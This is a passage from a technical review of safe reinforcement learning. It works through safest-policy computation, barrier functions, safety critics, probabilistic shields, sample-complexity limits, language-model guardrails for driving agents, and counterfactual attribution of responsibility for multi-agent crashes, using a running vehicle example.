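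Reversing this test does not work for lower bounds. The reversed test would accept any values that the recursion does not lower, including a risk of 1 in every state, yet the true risk at the Edge is 0.2. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require an upper bound on each state's distance from the unsafe set, assuming that the agent tries to stay away and the random outcomes are the worst possible. The distance is 1 at the Edge, because any action there can cause an immediate crash. It is infinite on the Road, because the driver can park, so no positive lower bound on the Road's risk can pass the test.

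### From the risks to a policy

Once we have the correct risks over an infinite horizon, we can build a safest policy by choosing, in each state, any action that attains the minimum. The proof is short. Under such a policy, the average of V* over the possible next states equals V* in the current state. By repetition, the expected value of V* after k steps is still V*(s₀), its value at the start. But V* is 1 in the unsafe set and never negative elsewhere, so this expected value is at least the probability that the system is in the unsafe set after k steps:

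$$P^{\pi}(s_k\in U)\le E^{\pi}[V^*(s_k)]=V^*(s_0).$$

Since the unsafe set is absorbing, letting k grow shows that the policy's total violation probability is at most V*(s₀). V*(s₀) is the least achievable risk, so the two are equal.

The same rule fails when the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a set. Suppose a driver on the Road can either park or drive to a destination, and driving there always succeeds, so the maximum probability of arriving is 1. Parking attains this maximum at every step, because the driver can still be certain of arriving by driving later, but a driver who always parks never arrives. The inequality above still holds, but it now gives only an upper bound on the probability of success, and we need a lower bound.

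*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* calls a policy "thrifty" if it never gives up any of the best achievable probability of reaching the target, and "equalizing" if it eventually reaches the target with that probability. The driver who always parks is thrifty but not equalizing. An optimal policy must be both. The problem does not arise if every policy is certain to reach either the target or the unsafe set in finite time, which the paper's main theorem assumes. In a finite model without that property, one can choose maximising actions that also have some chance of bringing the system closer to the target.

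Even for minimisation, the proof requires the correct risk values. If we used the false solution that assigns a risk of 1 to every state, all actions would tie and driving fast forever would look as good as parking. Stopping value iteration too early is just as bad. After two rounds in the parking example, the estimated risk at the Edge is 0.19, attained by "hold". A driver who always chose "hold" there would be certain to crash eventually, although the lowest achievable risk is only 0.2.

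An upper bound that passes Chatterjee and colleagues' test protects against this mistake. If we choose the actions that minimise the bound's expected value, the bound cannot increase on average from one step to the next, so the proof above shows that the policy's risk is no higher than the bound. With the proposed values of 0 and 0.25, the expected bound is 0.2 for braking and 0.325 for holding. The rule therefore selects braking, and it guarantees a risk of at most 0.25 without requiring us to calculate the exact risk.

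### Continuous states

Position, speed and angle vary continuously, so a table with one row per state is impossible. Abate and colleagues extended the backward recursion to such systems in 2008. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, restate the result in terms of the probability of staying in a safe set A until the last step N:

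$$W_N(x)=1,\qquad W_k(x)=\max_u\int_A W_{k+1}(x')\,P(dx'\mid x,u)\qquad\text{for } x\in A.$$

The sum over possible next states becomes an integral, and the least achievable risk is 1 − W. Deterministic policies that depend only on the state and time are still enough, for the same reasons as before.

When the set of actions is infinite, the least achievable risk over an infinite horizon can differ from the limit of the least achievable risks over finite horizons. In an example from *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes*, the agent starts at 0, chooses any positive whole number n and jumps to it, then counts down by one per step to 1, the forbidden state. Over any fixed horizon, the agent can choose a number large enough to avoid reaching 1 in time, so the least achievable risk is 0. Over an infinite horizon, every choice eventually leads to 1, so the risk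 is 1.

The same work gives a condition that excludes such cases and bounds the error from stopping early. A state is undecided if it is neither unsafe nor part of a perfect refuge. Suppose that from any undecided state, whatever the controller does, the system has a probability of at least 1 − β of leaving the undecided states within m steps. The error after mn rounds of the recursion is then at most βⁿ. If β is one half, the error is below one in a million after 20m rounds.

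The integral is still hard to calculate, because there is one optimisation problem for each of infinitely many states. The simplest remedy is to divide the safe set into a grid of cells, choose one representative point in each, and run the ordinary recursion on those points. Researchers have derived bounds on the resulting error, but Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the error generally grows in proportion to the number of steps.

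A more careful grid method accounts for every point in a cell. The probability of moving to another cell can vary from point to point, so the program records the lowest and highest probability of moving between each pair of cells. It then runs the recursion with the most dangerous probabilities in these ranges, which gives a guaranteed upper bound on the violation probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, as the cells shrink, this bound converges to the lowest achievable violation probability and the resulting policy converges to a safest policy.

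*Barrier functions* avoid the grid. A barrier function B is never negative and is at least 1 throughout the unsafe set, so it acts as a rough danger score. If the expected score rises by at most β in any one step from a safe state, with β not negative, then after T steps it has risen by at most βT. Since the score is at least 1 after a violation, the violation probability is at most

$$B(x_0)+\beta T.$$

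The running example without "park" illustrates this for a driver who goes slowly on the Road and brakes at the Edge. Let the danger score be 0 on the Road, 0.2 at the Edge and 1 after a crash. From the Road, the expected score rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per step. From the Edge, it stays at 0.2. Starting on the Road, the risk over ten steps is therefore at most 10 × 0.01 = 10%, and the true risk is 8.4%. Over 100 steps, the bound is an uninformative 100%, while the true risk is 62%. The bound is loose because it adds the largest expected rise at every step, wherever the vehicle is.

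Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the two methods on a point that moves along a line. The point starts anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1. It is not controlled, and at each of ten steps it receives a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1. For the worst starting position, the true violation probability is 1.2%.

| Method | Guaranteed upper bound on the violation probability |
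|---|---|
| Grid with cells 0.1 wide | 25% |
| Grid with cells 0.02 wide | 2.5% |
| Barrier function, polynomial of degree 4 | 17% |
| Barrier function, polynomial of degree 16 | 16% |
| Barrier function, small neural network | 20% |

Making the polynomial more complicated soon stops improving the bound, while refining the grid brings it close to the true value. But this system is simple and one-dimensional, so a fine grid takes little computation. For systems with linear or polynomial dynamics, finding a barrier function often requires solving only one optimisation problem, with no cells. Searching for a barrier and a policy together is harder, and current methods typically improve one while holding the other fixed. These methods do not generally converge to the safest policy.

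Schmid and Lygeros use a third method, which turns the whole recursion into one linear program. Its unknowns are the functions W₀, W₁ and so on, and its constraints require each function to be at least as large as the right-hand side of the recursion for every state and action. Minimising a weighted average of the functions gives the highest probability of staying safe. The program has infinitely many unknowns and constraints, so in practice solving it requires approximating the functions, for example with combinations of a few simple curves.

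Errors at a single point, or in any other set with zero weight, do not affect the weighted average, so an optimal solution may greatly overstate safety there. A policy read from this solution may then choose an action that steers the system exactly to such a point, because that action looks much safer than it is. This cannot happen in a finite model if every state has a positive weight.

### When the probabilities or the state are uncertain

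So far the transition probabilities have been exact. Real estimates come with margins of error, and an *interval MDP* represents these by giving each probability a lower and an upper limit. The careful grid already produces a model of this kind. The *robust* policy minimises the worst-case risk:

$$V_n(s)=\min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{n-1}(s').$$

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every set of next-state probabilities that respects the limits and adds up to 1. To find the worst one, the program sorts the possible next states by risk, gives each its minimum probability, and assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first.

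Uncertainty can change the safest action. Suppose the driver at the Edge knows that braking crashes with probability 0.2, but knows only that holding crashes with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. With one step left, holding is better, since its worst case is 0.12. With two steps left, holding twice has a worst case of 1 − 0.88² = 0.2256, compared with 0.20 for braking first, so the robust driver brakes. A driver who knows that holding crashes with probability 0.1 would hold instead.

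These limits are usually independent for each state and action, which can make the method too cautious. For example, if ice makes braking more dangerous and a dry road makes holding more dangerous, the robust calculation may combine the worst case for braking with the worst case for holding, even though no single road surface produces both.

A different problem arises when the agent cannot see the state. In a *partially observable* MDP it receives only noisy or incomplete observations, and must act on a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. Imagine that fog hides the vehicle's position for one step, with three steps left. The driver can keep steady, which has the effect of "slow" on the Road and "hold" at the Edge, or press the brake, which works as before at the Edge but unsettles the vehicle on the Road as much as driving fast. Using the risks for three steps in the first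 table, we get:

- keep steady: 0.01425 on the Road, 0.271 at the Edge
- press the brake: 0.0235 on the Road, 0.204 at the Edge

Braking is safer if the probability of being at the Edge is above about 12%. In general, the safest policy assigns an action to every possible belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs even with only two states.

The belief may also have to include whether the system has been safe in the past. *Approximate Safety Verification and Control of Partially Observable Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lesser and Oishi, 2014) allows a system to leave the safe set and return, so the controller has to track both the system's likely current position and the probability that it has been safe all along. If the unsafe set is absorbing, the current state already shows whether the system has ever been unsafe.

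For a finite horizon and finitely many states, the highest achievable probability of staying safe is exactly the maximum of a finite number of linear functions of the belief, but that number grows extremely fast with the horizon. With two actions and two possible observations, Lesser and Oishi's formula gives 2 functions for one step, 128 for three and over two billion for five. Many of these may be redundant, but computing an exact solution is still often infeasible, so Lesser and Oishi calculate the best function only at a sample of beliefs. Leaving functions out can only lower the maximum, so the result never overstates the probability of staying safe, apart from errors due to approximating continuous states and observations.

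### How large can the model be?

For a fully observed model with known probabilities, the safest policy can be computed in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026) that this guarantee comes from the linear program. Over an infinite horizon, value iteration can take exponentially long, and so can policy iteration, which starts with a complete policy and repeatedly improves it. In practice, however, these two methods are often faster than linear programming. Hartmanns and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of benchmarks and found that optimistic value iteration was a sensible default, although other methods did better in particular settings. This version of value iteration raises its estimates from 0, guesses an upper bound slightly above them, and checks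 the guess with the same kind of one-step test that Chatterjee and colleagues use.

Kohlen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds that interval iteration needs, based on the smallest transition probability and on how many steps the system may need to reach a state it never leaves. If these are 0.1 and 10, the limit is over a trillion rounds for an accuracy of one in a million. Most real models need far fewer. They tested their program on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, using a desktop processor and 128 gigabytes of memory. Every run reached an accuracy of one in a million within ten minutes.

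Those times exclude building the model, which can take longer than solving it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process for Storm, an open-source *model checker* (a program that calculates whether a model meets a formal requirement). The user writes a short description of the system, including its possible actions and their effects. Storm expands this into a full list of states and transitions, simplifies it, and solves the equations. It can then return the best policy as well as the probability.

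Short descriptions can produce large models. The tutorial's example is a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) reports running times that include this expansion, for a harder kind of question that relates the probabilities of reaching different sets of states. Its tool solved some problems with a million states in under ten minutes and spent almost all of that time building the model. The tool timed out on another problem of nearly the same size, so the number of states alone does not determine the difficulty.

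The more serious limit is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables used to describe the system. The four vehicles in Niu and colleagues' study have 4,096 joint states, while eight such vehicles would have nearly 17 million and twelve about 69 billion. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore still exponential in the number of vehicles.

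Continuous systems have the same problem, because each new variable multiplies the number of cells in the grid. The pendulum of Omidi and colleagues had two variables, and a grid of 201 values for each gave about 40,000 states. Two linked pendulums have four variables, so the same grid would give about 1.6 billion states, sixteen times as many as the largest models that Kohlen and colleagues tested. Barrier functions are also harder to use in high dimensions. Laurenti and Lahijanian explain that the number of terms in a polynomial barrier can grow exponentially with the dimension, and that the computation needed to prove a neural network is a valid barrier grows similarly.

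## How is the safest policy approximated when the model is unknown or too large?

Dynamic programming needs a list of every state and every transition probability. A robot that sees through a camera has no such list, and for a dozen vehicles the list is too long to use. In these cases, researchers use recorded or simulated experience to estimate the risk of violating the safety constraint, usually with a neural network, and the controller chooses actions using those estimates.

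### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows some policy. Each training example is a single transition, consisting of a state, an action, the next state, and whether that next state is unsafe. The training data must include some violations, because the critic cannot learn to predict them without examples.

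In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) therefore caused violations on purpose before the robot began to learn its task. In their navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm had to lift one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random errors near it. They used 20,000 transitions for the block task but found that 1,000 were enough for good performance.

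The update rule is a sampled version of the backward recursion. After a transition from s to s′, the critic moves its estimate a small step η towards a target:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],\qquad Q=1 \text{ on } U.$$

Here a′ is the next action and γ is the discount factor. Suppose all estimates outside Crashed start at 0, with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The driver holds at the Edge and crashes, so the target is 0.95 and the estimate for holding there rises to 0.095. In the next record, the driver goes fast on the Road, drifts to the Edge and holds. The target is 0.95 × 0.095 ≈ 0.09, so the estimate for going fast on the Road rises to about 0.009, although going fast never causes a crash directly. Over many updates, the estimates also rise for earlier decisions that led to the crash.

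With a neural network, training applies the same rule by reducing a squared error over large batches of transitions. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two networks and use the higher of the two risk estimates to guard against underestimating the risk.

If a′ is the action that the agent's current policy would take, the critic estimates the risk of that policy. If a′ is instead the action with the lowest estimated risk, the critic approximates the lowest achievable risk, and choosing the action with the lowest estimate in every state approximates the safest policy.

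### The discounting bias

With a discount factor below 1, the critic no longer estimates the probability of a violation, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.95, a certain crash 50 steps ahead scores 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. An action with a 0.2 chance of crashing at the next step, followed by permanent safety, scores 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so a policy that minimises the critic's estimate chooses the certain crash.

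The error may correct itself if the danger is due at a fixed time. Suppose a fallback takes over when the score exceeds 0.1. The score for a certain crash passes 0.1 when the crash is 44 steps away, which may leave plenty of time to avoid it. With a small constant risk, the score doesn't rise over time. If holding at the Edge carried a 0.5% risk per step, holding forever would score 0.087 at every step, so the fallback would never take over and the vehicle would eventually crash.

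Setting γ to 1 removes the bias but brings back the false solutions of the undiscounted recursion. If the critic starts with an estimate of 0.5 for parking, that estimate never changes when γ = 1, but falls to 0 when γ = 0.95. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a related problem when they raised the discount factor too far. High estimates spread so widely across their maps of learned risk that the critic no longer separated safe states from unsafe ones.

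*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids ordinary discounting in two ways. It trains its fallback policy with "eventual discounting", which penalises every violating path equally, whenever the violation happens. To decide when to switch to the fallback, one version of the method learns a separate estimate for each number of steps left, up to a fixed horizon. The estimate for zero steps is fixed, so the false solutions disappear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also trains a critic to predict safety over a fixed number of steps, but uses it to adjust a proposed action instead of replacing it.

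### A second policy as a fallback

Recovery RL trains a *task policy* only to earn reward and a *recovery policy* only to lower the critic's score. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it if the action's score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action, either with a network trained to output low-scoring actions or by planning in a learned model of the environment.

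After an override, the task policy must still learn from the outcome. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome as if the agent had taken the proposed action, which makes the override part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. Goodall and Belardinelli object that the task policy can keep proposing dangerous actions with high rewards, so they give each rejected action a value of zero, the lowest possible value when rewards are never negative.

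Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot that had to move its tip to within two millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. They measured the ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and three times better on the robot. They ran each method three times on the robot. The ratio depends on both skill and safety, since doubling the successes improves it about as much as halving the violations.

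In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. The critic had detected the danger, but either too late or when the recovery policy was too weak to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the critic could also be used to alert a human supervisor. The result also shows that a policy trained to minimise a critic's risk estimate can be far from the safest policy. In the two block-lifting tasks, planning with a learned model worked much better than a network trained directly on the critic, perhaps because planning could compensate for the critic's errors.

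This critic is also flawed because it estimates the risk of the combined policy, including whatever the task policy will do later. Suppose the driver can park, the task policy always chooses to go fast, and the threshold is 0.05. If the combined policy goes fast whenever it is on the Road, it will eventually crash, so an accurate undiscounted critic gives "fast" a risk of 1 and blocks it. The combined policy then parks. Now the risk of going fast once and leaving everything after that to the fallback is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the critic allows "fast" again. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki found the same alternation in a simpler learner.

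Goodall and Belardinelli similarly argue that the combined policy's critic can block actions from which a good fallback could still recover. Their own critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then switching to the fallback, so "fast" always scores 0.02. This score is stable, but if the driver may go fast at every step, the risk accumulates and the probability of a crash approaches 1.

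### Shields and the risk budget

A *probabilistic shield* computes the least achievable risk after each action and blocks the actions for which it is too high. For the vehicle with "park" and an unlimited horizon, the risks are:

| State | Action | Least risk after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Road | park | 0 |
| Road | slow | 0.01 |
| Road | fast | 0.02 |
| Edge | brake | 0.20 |
| Edge | hold | 0.28 |

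With a fixed limit of 0.1, the shield allows everything on the Road and nothing at the Edge, so it needs an exception for the least dangerous action. A relative rule, which allows any action within 0.05 of the best, permits only braking at the Edge. But both rules let the driver go fast on every visit to the Road, and neither limits the total risk.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a number to the state. This "safety level" q is the violation probability that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also chooses a new level q′(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

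$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q,\qquad q'(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

The first condition prevents the average level from rising. In the second, β(s′) is an upper bound on the least achievable risk from s′, computed in advance by interval iteration, so the agent always keeps enough in reserve for the safest policy to take over. (If the agent randomises its action, the first condition applies to the average over actions.)

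Suppose the driver starts on the Road with p = 0.05 and wants to go fast. This has a 0.1 chance of leading to the Edge, where the level must be at least 0.2, so 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of p must be reserved for that outcome. Dividing the remaining 0.03 by the 0.9 chance of staying on the Road gives a level of about 0.033 there. After a second fast step, the level on the Road is about 0.015. A third would need 0.02, so the shield blocks it, but "slow" needs only 0.01. After that the driver has to park. If the vehicle reaches the Edge, the driver must brake and then park. The total risk of fast, fast, slow and park is 0.0461. With a third fast step instead of the slow one, it would be 0.0542.

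The safety proof resembles the one for the safest policy. The level starts at p, cannot rise on average, and equals 1 after a violation, so the violation probability is at most p. This guarantee covers every policy that learns inside the shield, however bad it is at the task, so it holds from the first step of training. If β is exact, the shield also allows every policy that meets the limit, because such a policy can use its own future risks as the levels. The best policy inside the shield is then the best of all policies that meet the limit. If β is only close to exact, the reward is close to the best, provided some policy has a risk strictly below p.

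The method requires the transition probabilities that affect safety, but not the rewards or the rest of the environment. In Pacman, for instance, the shield needs the positions of the player and the ghost and can ignore the coins. The experiments used these settings:

| Task | States | Risk limit | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
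| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every task. In the grid tasks it also reached the goal almost every time. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially in the bridge tasks, where the shortest route runs straight through lava. Two standard methods for constrained MDPs, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, learned to respect the limits but earned much less reward. Part of the difference came from the strict limits. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relaxed the limit to 50%, CPO approached the best policy in media streaming and the small colour-bomb grid, though more slowly than the shielded agent. (Anyone implementing the method should note that the printed algorithm defines β with a maximum over policies, where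 the text correctly has a minimum.)

Choosing a level for every possible next state makes the learning problem larger. Goodall and Belardinelli use a simpler rule. They set a limit εₜ for each step, with the limits summing to at most the total ε, and let the task policy act only if its action followed by the fallback has a risk below εₜ. Splitting the total evenly can be far too strict. A 10% limit over 100 steps leaves 0.1% per step, which blocks even "slow" and makes the driver park forever. In practice, they subtract only the immediate risk of each action from the total and keep the rest for later steps.

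Their theorem is not quite true. It bounds the total risk by ε if the fallback's own risk from the start is also below ε, but the risk allowed by the step limits adds to the fallback's risk. For example, if the vehicle starts at the Edge and ε is 0.21, braking and then parking meets the condition with a risk of 0.2. If the step limits are 0 for the first step, 0.03 for the second and 0 afterwards, the fallback brakes first. With probability 0.8 the driver is then on the Road and may go fast once, at a further risk of 0.02. The total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.216, which is above ε. The theorem does hold if the fallback is completely safe from the start, as it is on the Road.

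Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two shields on four tasks with known probabilities:

| Task | Risk limit | Violations, step limits | Violations, safety levels | Reward, step limits | Reward, safety levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | 4.9% | 1.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 0% | 2.2% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
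| Small Pacman | 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Each method exceeded the limit once, by an amount within the reported margin of error. The step limits gave higher rewards in all four tasks, although the safety levels permit the best policy in theory. Allowing more policies evidently helps little if the learning algorithm cannot find the good ones.

### When the probabilities come from samples

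If the probabilities are unknown, one can estimate them and build the shield as before, but a small sample can make a dangerous action look safe. A driver who brakes ten times at the Edge has an 11% chance of seeing no crash, and would then estimate the risk of braking as zero.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with a confidence interval. If there are no crashes in ten attempts, a 95% interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to 31%. They build the shield for the worst probabilities inside the intervals, so that with high confidence it is also safe for the true ones. Their experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built from point estimates often failed to meet the safety limit when samples were few. The robust shields met it every time, but agents using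 them earned less reward until samples were plentiful. In one version of Pacman, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

Most of the support for this guarantee comes from the mathematical proof. The tests alone would be weak evidence, because each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% risk of a violation per episode gets through 15 episodes without one 46% of the time.

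The proof needs an assumption that samples cannot supply, because however often the driver brakes without crashing, a crash could still be possible but rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Brorholt and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the first assumption and estimate the probabilities while the agent explores, so they must also decide when to recompute the shield.

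Some such assumption is unavoidable if safety has to last forever. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove this for goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never reach q" or "eventually reach h". An algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability and after a number of samples fixed in advance, only if it is always possible to tell within some fixed number of steps whether the goal has been met. This condition holds for "avoid q for 100 steps" but not for "never reach q", since q could still be reached after any fixed number of steps.

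The proof uses two environments. In the first, the agent starts in state g and has two actions. One leads to a permanently safe state h with probability p, and the other leads to the forbidden state q with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in g. The second environment is the same except that the effects of the two actions are swapped. In either environment, an agent that always takes the safe action never reaches q, and one that always takes the unsafe action is certain to reach it eventually.

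Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, the two environments look the same and it can only guess. The chance of seeing no such transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of a bad policy below δ, the algorithm therefore needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. A simulator that lets the algorithm test any state at will does not help, because the bound counts samples however the algorithm chooses them.

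A finite horizon removes the problem because a wrong guess then makes little difference when p is small. Over 100 steps with p at one in a million, the wrong action reaches q with a probability of at most 0.0001. A known minimum probability also restores the guarantee, since it rules out very small values of p. Knowing how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour restores it too. An algorithm can instead output a bound on how far from optimal its policy might be, but that bound may be so large that it guarantees nothing.

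Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's eventual risk exceeds the step limit, its risk within a known number of steps, H, also exceeds that limit. In Yang and colleagues' example, H would have to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, so fixing H assumes that p is not too small. The version of Goodall and Belardinelli's method that estimates the transition probabilities needs a number of samples for each state and action that grows with the square of H and with the number of states. This is feasible for a small grid but not for camera images.

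When an algorithm stops after a million safe steps, the data alone cannot show that its policy is close to the safest one over an unlimited future. The theorem does not imply that learning fails in any particular environment, however. Many algorithms converge to the right policy if they run forever, and they may get there quickly.

### Learned fallbacks in larger systems

When a system has too many states to list in a table, the fallback policy's quality depends mostly on its data and its model of the world. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) studied a robot whose dynamics change, for example because a motor loses power. They trained a critic on records from several versions of the robot so that it could adapt to a new version with 10 to 100 times less data. This reduced violations by up to half in simulation.

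*SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy on examples of successful recovery instead of deliberate failures. Human operators steered the robot back from near-failure in 150 recordings per simulated task and 200 on real hardware. The policy learns to lower the predicted risk while staying close to what the operators did, because a critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that nobody has tried. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) relies more on prediction, and its critic uses a learned model of the world to simulate what would follow an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a fallback that tries to return the system to a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. The shield accepts an action only if the fallback is likely enough to get back there within a set number of steps.

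Goodall and Belardinelli extended their method to the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the system had to track the time since the pickup as well as the current image. Over five runs for each rule, the method scored higher than the other safe-learning methods and kept violations low. Under another rule, which mostly described good play, an agent with no safety training also had few violations, so the result for that rule is weaker evidence for the fallback.

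*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents in which a large language model chooses actions such as purchases or steering commands. The usual safeguard for such agents blocks outputs that look dangerous. Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking does not help when a car is already heading for an obstacle, because doing nothing also causes a crash. They used the simulated outcomes of whole action sequences to fine-tune a small language model as both critic and fallback.

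Their critic estimates how close the system will come to failure, rather than the probability of a violation. This margin could be the smallest distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget, and the fallback tries to make it as large as possible. If nothing is random and failure can be avoided, optimising either measure avoids it. With randomness, the two can disagree because the method averages future margins. For example, a certain overspend of $1 has an average margin of −1, while a 10% chance of overspending by $20, with $1 left over otherwise, has an average margin of −1.1. A policy that maximises the average margin would choose the certain violation, while the safest policy would take the 10% risk.

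In the first test, the models had to steer a simulated car past obstacles using only a written description of the scene. Each fallback policy drove the whole way.

| Fallback policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with direct access to the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
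| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, but a failure rate of nearly 19% is far from the guarantees available in small models. Even the policy with full information failed 13% of the time. The guardrail's critic also overestimated the fallback, flagging only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover.

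Pandya and colleagues then let other language models drive and used the guardrail only to override them. They compared the guardrail with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, retrained to detect actions that would cause a crash at the next step. This filter had the lowest failure rate only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, and it did not help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a fallback policy brought little improvement, even when that policy drove well on its own, because it was usually too late to avoid a crash that was one step away.

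The results outside driving are more limited. In a shopping task, the guardrail had to remove items from a basket until it cost less than $50. It succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In a separate driving test, the guardrail gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver ignored advice that did not sound urgent. The guardrail's prompt included the correct steering action, so these tests measured how well it persuaded the driver and chose when to intervene, rather than whether it could find a safe manoeuvre. All this training also depends on a simulator that reliably detects when an action has led to harm, and no such simulator exists yet for many tasks that people give to language-model agents.

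## How is the safest policy used to divide responsibility for an accident?

After a crash, insurers, courts and engineers want to know how much each party contributed to it. Niu and colleagues note that working this out takes human labour or close familiarity with the setting, and they propose calculating it from a record of the crash and a model of the traffic. Their method replays the crash step by step, replaces some of the agents' actions with safe ones, and measures how much the risk falls. An agent's *degree of responsibility* (DoR) is its share of the total reduction in risk.

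### The model and the record

A *multi-agent MDP* is a Markov decision process in which several agents act at once. The state s describes all n agents. Each agent i chooses its own action, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of the next state depends on the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). If we treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, we can compute its safest policy as before. This *joint safest policy* minimises the probability that any agent violates the constraint, and V*(s) is the lowest risk the team could achieve from s if it cooperated perfectly.

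The investigator also needs a full record of the accident, meaning the path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T that ends when the system enters the unsafe set. The method uses only the actions the agents took, so the investigator doesn't have to guess what they would have done in other situations.

Suppose a car and a lorry approach a crossing on different roads. While they are still far apart, the car speeds and the lorry drives safely. Because of the speeding they are certain to reach the crossing together. If the car had kept to the limit, they would have passed at different times, with no danger to either. Near the crossing each driver can brake or carry on, and the road is slippery:

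| Who brakes near the crossing | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| only the car | 0.4 |
| only the lorry | 0.7 |
| both | 0.2 |

Neither driver brakes, and they crash.

### Replaying one step at a time

For every step t and every coalition Y (any subset of the agents), Niu and colleagues construct a *counterfactual world* that starts from the system's actual state at step t. At that step, the members of Y act safely and the other agents repeat their recorded actions. From the next step on, all agents follow the joint safest policy.

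The risk in this world comes from the *joint Q-function*, which gives the violation probability if the team takes the joint action a in state s and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

If $a_t^Y$ denotes the joint action in which the members of Y act safely and the others repeat themselves, the risk is $Q(s_t,a_t^Y)$. The example has two steps and four possible coalitions:

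| Who acts safely at this step | Risk, replaying the first step | Risk, replaying the second step |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.2 | 1 |
| the car | 0 | 0.4 |
| the lorry | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| both | 0 | 0.2 |

The 0.2 in the first row may look odd, because nobody's action has changed and the real journey ended in a crash. But in this replay the car speeds and then both drivers brake, as the safest policy requires, so the risk is only 0.2. (Other measures make different assumptions about the remaining agents, and the division can change a great deal as a result.)

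### From risks to shares

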